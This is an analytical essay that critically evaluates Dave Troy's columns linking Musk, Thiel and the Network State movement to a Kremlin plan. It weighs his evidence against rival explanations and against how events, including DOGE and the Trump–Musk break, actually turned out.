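Direct dealings between Musk and the Kremlin would be much better evidence than quotations, and there may have been some. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had been in regular contact with senior Russians, including Putin, since late 2022. The passages that emptywheel quotes, which rely on unnamed officials and intelligence sources, say Musk also spoke to Sergei Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff. The US Justice Department had just accused Kiriyenko of creating some 30 domains to spread disinformation. The sources did not know what he and Musk discussed. Musk had said in 2022 that he had spoken to Putin only once, about space, and the Kremlin denied that he and Putin were in regular contact.

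Even if the Journal's report is accurate, it suggests a different explanation from Troy's. Musk supported Ukraine at first. One of the Journal's sources described Kremlin pressure on his businesses later in 2022 and "implicit threats against him", and his public view of the war changed at about that time. SpaceX restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink in offensive operations, and Musk said he feared that an attack on Crimea could start a nuclear war. Fear of the Kremlin, or of nuclear war, explains this better than Cosmism does, since Moscow would have had little need to threaten someone who already shared its aims.

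Musk has not consistently acted in Russia's favour either. Ukraine's army has continued to depend on Starlink, and in February 2026 SpaceX worked with the Ukrainian defence ministry to cut off terminals that Russian troops were using.

Troy sees Musk's purchase of Twitter as part of the same campaign. He was in the audience at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2022, on the morning Musk announced his bid, and heard him speak of building a future that people could be excited about. Troy thought this fitted the Cosmist idea of "evolving mankind", though such hopeful talk about the future is common at TED conferences. The private messages Troy cites from the weeks before the deal suggest a more immediate motive, since Musk's friends were urging him to buy the company to protect free speech and defeat the "woke mind virus".

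Musk then spent the summer trying to get out of the purchase, and completed it only after Twitter sued him. That is odd if he needed the platform for a geopolitical plan, although he may have wanted a lower price. The site has been useful to Moscow under Musk, but we can't infer from this why he bought it. It carried Tucker Carlson's two-hour interview with Putin in 2024, and Musk has amplified pro-Russian accounts.

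### Muskism as a rival explanation

The historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff explain Musk without reference to Russian philosophy. In *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (2026), a podcast with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Tarnoff defined "Muskism", the title of their book, as "the promise of sovereignty through technology". A government buys Musk's rockets or satellite links to become more self-reliant in an unstable world, but then finds itself relying on Musk. They regard him as a capitalist with an unusual talent for using the state. A $465 million federal loan helped Tesla survive the financial crisis. By 2025, according to The New Republic's review of the book, SpaceX carried out 95% of American orbital launches.

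This explains some of Troy's evidence rather well. Musk's power over Ukraine's communications gives him leverage over everyone concerned, including Ukraine's allies. In March 2025 he boasted that the Ukrainian front would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and when Poland's foreign minister objected, Musk told him to be quiet and called him a "small man". Musk's ability to move markets is reason enough for him to talk about cryptocurrency, though Troy treats his enthusiasm for it as an attack on the dollar. When Musk added a bitcoin hashtag to his Twitter profile in January 2021, bitcoin's price rose 20% within an hour.

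Slobodian and Tarnoff also offer an American explanation for his transhumanism. They date what they call his "cyborg turn" to the mid-2010s, when he decided that the answer to dangerous AI was to "merge with AI". They link this turn to a bipartisan consensus about where the country should put its money and talent.

Their theory is weaker at explaining the politics that cost Musk money, such as the quarrels that drove away many of Tesla's liberal customers. When they describe his trolling as "infrastructure", they may be mistaking temperament for strategy, as Troy often does. Still, the loans, launch contracts and price movements are documented, and Musk's dependence on Washington gives him a strong interest in a solvent American government.

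### Project Russia

Troy's most explicit Russian source on the dollar is *Project Russia*, a series of books that circulated among officials between 2005 and 2010. According to Troy's summary in *“Project Russia,” Unknown in the West, Reveals Putin's Playbook* (2024), the books argue that democracies decay because they run on material desire and easily manipulated voters, and that Russia is morally superior and must fight them. They predict that the struggle will end in a "controlled global collapse", after which an enlightened elite led by a "Prince-Monk" will govern a single state with a single religion. Yuri Shalyganov, whom Russian bloggers named as the main author in 2010, predicted that the old world order would crash with the dollar.

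These books matter a great deal if Putin follows them. Troy's evidence is that a major publisher issued them, that at least three million people read them, and that many believe the Kremlin commissioned them. He describes Shalyganov's connection to the FSB, Russia's security service, as a rumour, but later in the column he writes of "the Kremlin's design" as an established fact. The one scholarly study he recommends is Lynn Corum's 2018 article in the *South Central Review*, whose title calls the series a bestseller of "Putin's Kremlin".

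Officials can like a bestseller without acting on it. Putin shares at least one of the books' complaints, that a "Golden Billion" people in rich countries consume most of the world's resources. But Laruelle warns that the content of a nationalist doctrine doesn't show where its authors stand with the Kremlin, since many such authors compete for the Kremlin's favour. She judges that even the Izborsky Club failed to win the presidential administration over to its doctrine.

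The books would also be an odd manifesto for Musk, whom Troy describes as apparently Putin's "point person in the United States". They are hostile to consumer capitalism, and a passage Troy quotes is obviously sarcastic about the rest of humanity living on the resources of Mars. Troy offers no evidence that Musk has read them, and they had no English translation when Troy discussed them on RUSI's podcast *Could Project Russia Destroy the West?*. According to America 2.0's *The Ideas Behind Putin's War on the West*, Troy analysed the series for his own podcast with the help of Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool that summarises documents. The tool can give a fair idea of what the books contain, but not of how much influence they have in Moscow.

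The RUSI episode offers the best argument for reading these texts, which is that Hitler, Mao and Gaddafi all published their intentions and Putin's own writings practically announced the invasion of Ukraine. That is a good reason to read what autocrats publish, but an anonymous series with a rumoured connection to the security services deserves much less weight than Putin's 2021 essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians, which appeared under his own name and in a year when he was massing troops on the border.

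Crediting Moscow with too much influence is also dangerous. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), which takes Russian information warfare seriously, judges that Russian operations regularly fail, backfire or succeed only in part, and that the Kremlin's success abroad depends on the West accepting its claims about reality. Troy wrote that Putin had captured the American presidency through "his proxies Donald Trump and Elon Musk", and doubted that American institutions could comprehend the threat. The Kremlin would like Americans to believe this. The Trump administration's decision in October 2025 to impose sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies is evidence against his claim.

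To his credit, Troy set a date for checking his theory. He wrote that the "acid test" would come in the first half of 2025, when he expected tariffs, mass firings, severe budget cuts and possibly a debt default. He also thought Trump might force his cabinet through with recess appointments, which bypass the Senate. The tariffs and firings came, and the dollar lost about a tenth of its value against other major currencies. But Trump had campaigned on tariffs and on shrinking the bureaucracy, so both could be predicted without *Project Russia*. The Senate confirmed his cabinet by ordinary votes, and there was no default.

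### The Thiel column and the debt limit

Troy's *Peter Thiel and the American Apocalypse*, from July 2024, is about the possibility of a US government default. Congress limits how much the federal government may borrow. Once the Treasury reaches the limit and runs out of accounting manoeuvres, it can't pay all its bills. Moody's estimated in 2021 that a default could destroy six million jobs and $15 trillion in wealth. The limit was suspended until January 2025, and Troy argued that Thiel, Musk and their former PayPal colleagues David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale wanted the country to default. He wrote that their worldview "depends on" American bankruptcy, and that this aligned them with Christian nationalists and supporters of Putin.

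| Link in the column | Grade | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel was a main funder of J. D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign | Documented tie | Thiel helped make Vance's career |
| Musk and Lonsdale set up a political committee for Trump and Vance | Documented tie | They wanted that ticket to win |
| Vance wrote the foreword to a book by Kevin Roberts, an architect of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan | Documented tie | Vance endorsed Roberts's politics |
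| Musk wrote that default was "a matter of when, not if" | His own words, no link to anyone | He said he expected a default |
| The Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a bill to abolish the Federal Reserve, and Project 2025 floated the same idea | Mere resemblance | Some on the right want a different monetary system |
| The Russian economist Sergei Glazyev foresaw the collapse of dollar debt, as did the American Christian writer Gary North | Mere resemblance | People with different aims made similar forecasts |

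The documented ties are between Americans, and Troy was right to take them seriously. Musk went on to spend more than $250 million on the election. But the links to Moscow are all resemblances, and none of the documented ties concerns default. Troy quotes no one in Thiel's circle citing Glazyev. He places Glazyev close to the late conspiracy theorist Lyndon LaRouche, whose followers also promote the noosphere, but this only connects two critics of the dollar.

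Troy relies on Max Chafkin's biography to explain Thiel's motive. Chafkin writes that Thiel's fund bet on a depression after the 2008 crash and that the bet failed because of government rescues. Troy concludes, "Now, he's out for revenge." Chafkin's account supports the claim about the bet, but Troy is guessing that Thiel wants revenge.

In Musk's case, Troy relies on Musk's statements that the country is going bankrupt. In the Project Russia column, he counted at least 25 since March 2024. But people usually warn of bankruptcy because they want to cut spending. Troy himself has warned of default for years, and nobody supposes he wants one. A default would also have hurt the alleged plotters, since SpaceX and Thiel's data company Palantir both earn a great deal from federal contracts.

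Troy wrote that a victory for Kamala Harris was a "necessary but insufficient condition" for avoiding catastrophe. She lost, but the catastrophe didn't happen. On 4 July 2025 Trump signed a tax and spending law that raised the debt limit by $5 trillion, and the Treasury kept paying its bills. Vance, whom Troy, following Chafkin, had called an "extension" of Thiel, cast the deciding vote after the Senate split 50–50. Massie voted against the bill in the House. Musk strongly criticized it, partly because of the higher debt limit, and demanded a new bill with smaller deficits.

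Some people in Thiel's circle may still have hoped for a default, since people can fail to get what they want or change their minds. But Congress can cause a default simply by doing nothing. If Thiel had controlled Vance and wanted a default, Vance could have blocked the bill by withholding his vote, although Congress might then have raised the limit in some other way. The outcome therefore counts heavily against the plan as Troy described it.

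A prediction based on ordinary party politics would have been more accurate. Congressional Republicans brought the country close to default in 2011 and 2023, when Democrats held the White House, but dealt with the debt limit three times in Trump's first term without a comparable crisis. Based on that pattern, the risk of default in 2025 would have been greater if Harris had won.

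## The Network State and the takeover of government

Troy believes that Thiel, Musk and their friends want to bankrupt the government and replace it with the Network State, or something close to it.

The idea comes from Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. In *The Network State* (2022), he describes "a highly aligned online community" whose members raise money together to buy land in many countries and eventually persuade existing governments to recognise them as a country. His longer definition adds a founder, a cryptocurrency, a "moral innovation" and a census on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger that no single party controls). The moral innovation is one issue on which members think the rest of society is wrong. Srinivasan's examples include a society without sugar and another without the FDA, the American drug regulator.

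Srinivasan lists four stages in *The Network State*. The first, a startup society, is a founder with an online following. It becomes a network union when its members start to act together, for example by bargaining with companies. It becomes a network archipelago once it has places to live in several countries, and a network state once it has diplomatic recognition. He imagines a network state with 1.7 million people and an annual income of $157 billion.

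The best case for network states is that most people get their government by accident of birth and have little power to change it. One vote among millions makes hardly any difference, and emigrating is expensive. If people could join and leave states as easily as clubs, states would have to treat them well to keep them. An essay in the magazine The Point, by a child of immigrants to America, makes this argument and adds that Srinivasan rejects only the idea that America is the sole guardian of American values. From the New World's *The Network State Review Part 1* favors network states because they would allow moral experiments. Traditional Catholics, for example, could ban abortion in their community while socialists ran public healthcare in theirs. The review argues that most experiments would fail but would harm only the people who volunteered for them.

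That last claim is the weakest, because a girl born into the Catholic community did not agree to its abortion law, and people without savings can't easily leave.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, read the whole book in early 2025 and called it a "blueprint drawn in crayon". He asks who would run the fire service in an apartment that had joined a network state, who would clean the houses and deliver the packages, and whether those workers would have rights. He argues that Srinivasan doesn't understand the difference between membership and citizenship. Karpf still thinks the book matters, because very rich people take it seriously. Troy agrees that the movement is dangerous, but he sees a much more coherent purpose in it than Karpf does.

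### Troy's case against exit

Troy went to the first Network State conference, in Amsterdam in October 2023, and took photographs. He drew on the visit in *Decoding the "Network State"*, an essay he wrote for his newsletter shortly before Trump's second inauguration.

Troy begins with the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that markets would improve schools, housing and welfare. Friedman's grandson Patri wanted governments to compete, and promoted seasteading, or building settlements in international waters, with money from Thiel. Srinivasan then turned the idea into a movement. Troy also gives a large role to Curtis Yarvin, the programmer and blogger behind neoreaction, an anti-democratic school that wants states run like companies by a chief executive. He concludes that the Network State is an old idea with "a tech veneer". That idea is libertarian exit, or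 leaving a state's authority by founding a new jurisdiction instead of changing the state through politics.

Srinivasan probably wouldn't deny this ancestry, since his book discusses seasteading and micronations as earlier ways to start a country. But Milton Friedman fits it poorly, because he wanted the state to keep the courts, the army and the currency, and the school vouchers he championed are government money. Troy leaves out David Friedman, Milton's son and Patri's father, who argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that private firms could sell even policing and law, a position far closer to the Network State.

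Troy's essay omits a documented tie between four living members of the group, which is better evidence than he gives for them. Patri Friedman runs Pronomos Capital, a fund that invests in new cities, and Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan have all put money into it.

Troy's phrase "country club democracy" refers to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote with tokens they have bought. Srinivasan says that a DAO is not a network state, though his plan uses much of the same technology. The phrase may overstate how democratic DAOs are. Members of a country club usually have one vote each, whereas the research firm Chainalysis found in 2022 that in ten large DAOs fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the votes. But an undemocratic club doesn't harm democracy outside it, so Troy's claim that these schemes tend towards fascism holds only if they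 govern people who never joined.

### Gold and the *Protocols*

Troy found the talks about money the most telling in Amsterdam. Kathleen Tyson wanted the world to return to gold. Peter St. Onge predicted that the current system would collapse and said that a gold-backed currency from the BRICS countries, a group that includes Russia and China, would be "genuinely superior to the dollar". Troy wrote that these ideas are "straight out of" *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery first published in Russia in 1903 that purports to record a Jewish plot to rule the world.

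He cites no passage, and the *Protocols* contradict him on gold. In the twentieth protocol, the imaginary plotters boast that the gold standard has ruined every state that adopted it. They plan to replace it with money whose quantity rises with each birth and falls with each death. The historian Norman Cohn, in *Warrant for Genocide* (1967), connected the financial passages to the enemies of Sergei Witte, the minister who put Russia on the gold standard in 1897. Two of the best-known American promoters of the *Protocols*, Henry Ford and the radio priest Charles Coughlin, also attacked the gold standard. The modern case for gold draws much more on Ludwig von Mises, a Jewish economist who fled the Nazis.

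Troy has a point about a different part of the forgery, which depicts financiers who engineer crises and drive states deep into debt. Anyone who says a hidden clique of bankers controls the dollar is repeating that story, but Troy quotes neither speaker saying so. Because the *Protocols* helped to justify mass murder, a writer who ties named people to it should have stronger evidence than a shared dislike of paper money.

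The conference was full of cryptocurrency investors, who also had reason to enjoy hearing about the end of the dollar because they would profit from it. In March 2023 Srinivasan bet $1 million that hyperinflation would push bitcoin to $1 million within three months. Karpf recalls that he lost the bet.

Troy finally argues that the movement helps America's adversaries. He reasons that if the world is in an absolute conflict between two sides, exit helps the wrong one. Srinivasan would object that he presents his plan as an alternative to both Chinese control and American disorder. Easy exit would also threaten a government that limits how much money its citizens can take abroad, as China's does, more than it would threaten the United States.

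Troy's argument is stronger on sanctions. Srinivasan praises bitcoin in *The Network State* as money that states can't easily freeze or seize. Western sanctions on Russia depend on freezing and seizing money, and Russian firms have used cryptocurrency to get round them. So the movement may well help Moscow, whatever its members intend. That is a good argument for regulating crypto, but it doesn't show that the movement and Moscow share a plan.

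### What the movement has built

Exit itself has made little progress. Srinivasan opened his Network School in September 2024 at Forest City, a largely empty development in Malaysia, across the water from Singapore. Troy said it could take 150 students. Its students live under Malaysian law.

Próspera, a private city on the Honduran island of Roatán, has come closer to self-government, because a Honduran law on special zones let it write many of its own regulations. Honduras repealed that law in 2022, and its Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera stayed open and brought a claim against Honduras for almost $11 billion, nearly a third of the country's annual GDP. Its prospects probably improved in January 2026, when Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the zones, became president with Trump's endorsement.

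Trump promised in 2023 to build up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. In June 2025, Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase and the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey were pressing him to keep the promise, according to The Nerd Reich's *Elon Musk's War With White House Tests MAGA-Tech Pact*. At the start of 2026, there was still no law to carry out the plan.

### From exit to capture

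Troy thinks the people who want to leave the government are also trying to take it over. In a February 2025 column, he wrote that Yarvin's followers want to replace the federal government with a loose federation of small states that compete for residents on taxes and services. He and Durán discussed the Network State in the same terms in Dave Troy Presents' *The Nerd Reich with Gil Duran* (2025). On this view, founding new jurisdictions and breaking up the old one from inside lead to the same result.

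Some of this is well founded. Yarvin's "Patchwork" essays describe a world of small corporate states whose residents are customers. Srinivasan has also moved from exit towards takeover. On a 2023 podcast he called for "tech Zionism" in San Francisco, in which loyal "Grays" would ally with the police and win control of neighbourhoods. Troy's essay wrongly attributes this proposal to Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The correct attribution would have helped Troy's argument, because it shows that Srinivasan, the main theorist of exit, was planning to capture a city.

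Most of the national evidence is against a move toward a loose federation. Trump's second administration has concentrated power in the presidency. It has withheld money that Congress approved, and it has sent the National Guard into states whose governors objected. Nobody who wanted a loose federation would do these things. In Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, Slobodian extends his account of Musk to Silicon Valley's billionaires in general. He thinks they want the state to depend on them and don't want to escape it.

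The term "Network State" has also come to cover very different things. In The Nerd Reich's *'Bursts of authoritarianism'*, the military analyst John Robb says the United States is turning into one under Musk, and he welcomes it. A single continental country with an army is almost the opposite of what Srinivasan defined.

### Yarvin's influence on DOGE

Troy says he first wrote about Yarvin in 2017, when few political reporters had heard of him. J. D. Vance named Yarvin in a 2021 interview and proposed firing every mid-level bureaucrat. By 2025, many reporters were writing about Yarvin.

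It is harder to say how much Yarvin influenced DOGE. Troy wrote that Musk knew Yarvin's work and used it to recruit young men. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* reports that Yarvin had not met Musk as of January 2025, and that in March he gave the administration a C-minus. Both facts suggest that Yarvin was not the master strategist behind DOGE.

But Yarvin didn't need to meet Musk to influence the staff. A senior DOGE adviser told the Washington Post that Yarvin had given the "most crisp articulation" of the project, and called it an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles had read him. Yarvin had argued since about 2008 for retiring all government employees. The Bulwark concludes that he supplied a "permission structure", reasons that let people in Silicon Valley support things that might otherwise have embarrassed them. That seems about right, because the staff borrowed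 from him explicitly, while Musk's own decisions only resemble Yarvin's ideas.

Musk also had his own model in Twitter, where he had cut most of the staff after buying the company. DOGE's offer to federal workers who resigned had the subject line "Fork in the Road", which he had used in a 2022 email to Twitter's employees. Project 2025 had separately proposed a purge of the civil service. Ranger and Ranger (2025), in *Muskian Futurism*, count neoreaction as only one of several strands in Musk's politics, alongside libertarianism, futurism and self-interest. Troy himself reported Durán's view that Musk was largely improvising, and noted that Yarvin wanted experts, whereas Musk hired novices.

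### The columns of early 2025

Three weeks into Trump's term, Troy wrote in *Elon Musk and the American Endgame* that Musk was the real power in the administration. He alleged that Musk thought he could get away with overthrowing the government because Putin, Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman and others backed him.

As evidence, Troy cites the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev's praise of Musk, Xi's backing of Putin, and Musk's large interests in China. None of this shows that Xi was backing a coup in Washington. If Xi had a friend in charge there, it is hard to explain why Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% that April.

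Troy's claim that Andreessen was recruiting for DOGE is much better supported. The Washington Post had reported in January that Andreessen was finding candidates for jobs across the new administration, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner at his firm, became head of the federal personnel office. Andreessen had endorsed Trump in July 2024, complaining about how the Biden administration treated crypto and AI start-ups. He also has a link to neoreaction, as his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists Nick Land, the philosopher who coined the term "Dark Enlightenment" for the movement, among its "patron saints". His objections to regulation are probably enough to explain his politics, but Troy was right to pay attention to him.

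Later in February, in *Stop Musk Now Or Face Certain Collapse*, Troy argued that court orders were useless because the executive branch has to enforce them. He concluded that Musk "needs to be physically restrained". He suggested that postal inspectors or Treasury officials might take custody of him, the government might deport him, or the military might capture him as an "enemy combatant".

This is the worst argument in the columns. No prosecutor had charged Musk, an American citizen, with a crime. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that even a citizen captured during the war in Afghanistan had a right to contest his detention. The proposal also fails on Troy's own premises. The military and the Treasury take orders from the president. If Trump was doing what Musk wanted, nobody could lawfully have given the order, and officers who acted without it would have been carrying out a coup.

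### What happened next

Events tested a good many of Troy's claims within the year.

| Troy's claim in early 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Trump was "merely doing his bidding" | In March Trump told his cabinet that they, not Musk, were in charge of staff cuts. In May he withdrew the nomination of Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA, though he renominated him in November |
| In a clash with Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Musk might well win | Musk left at the end of May, and Wiles stayed |
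| Musk was trying to acquire TikTok | A group of investors including Oracle took over its American business in January 2026 |
| Musk's team was capturing the aviation regulator as a step towards global control of air travel | The government chose Peraton, an established contractor, to manage the rebuilding of air traffic control |
| Realistically, only a Republican split in Congress could stop him | He left without one |

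In January 2025 many people expected Trump and Musk to fall out. Troy wrote in *Who Can Stop Elon Musk?* that there were "reasons to question that narrative". He hedged, though, noting that Musk had enemies in Trump's movement and suggesting that he might be his own undoing. The break came on 5 June, after Musk attacked Trump's tax and spending bill. Fortune's *The rise and fall of the Elon Musk-Donald Trump partnership* (2025) called it perhaps the most widely predicted break-up in American political history. Durán had described Musk as a "ticking time bomb" in December 2024, after reading biographies of him and noticing that two vain men would have to share public attention. Troy was looking for a common project, which made the quarrel harder to predict.

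Musk and his first co-leader at DOGE, Vivek Ramaswamy, had proposed cutting $2 trillion in spending and 75% of the federal workforce (MPR News, 2025). DOGE shut down in late 2025 (Williams, 2026, *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*) and formally expired on 4 July 2026. By then it claimed to have saved $215 billion (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*). That figure is doubtful. In *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, criticised DOGE's itemised list of savings and found that it overstated the savings on leases alone by more than $80 million. Total federal spending rose in 2025.

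DOGE did harm even though it failed to save money, and Troy's alarm looks more justified than the calm of those who dismissed him. About 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025. The foreign aid agency USAID closed, and Brooke Nichols of Boston University, whom The Nerd Reich cites, estimated by June that the aid cuts had already caused as many as 300,000 deaths. Troy had warned in February about DOGE's access to sensitive records. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in court that DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved.

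Troy was also partly right about the courts. The Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records in June 2025, and in September it let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid. But he had also said that unless someone dealt with Musk at once, the country faced "certain failure with no chance of recovery". Nobody restrained Musk, but the opposition still won an election twenty-one months later.

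Musk and Trump had made up by then. Musk spent about $500 million on the 2026 midterms, according to Rivera's *Trump respondió a Elon Musk por su distanciamiento de MAGA y advirtió* (2026), but the Democrats still took Congress. In November he said that he was "not MAGA" and felt "pretty foolish" about the money, Scribner reported in *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup* (2026). Trump still called him a friend, and Musk reportedly went with him to China that week. Musk no longer runs any part of the government, but he still has serious power as a rich ally with access to the president and many government contracts. Two Arizona Democrats, Senator Ruben Gallego and Representative Yassamin Ansari, have suggested that Congress may investigate him once their party takes control in January.
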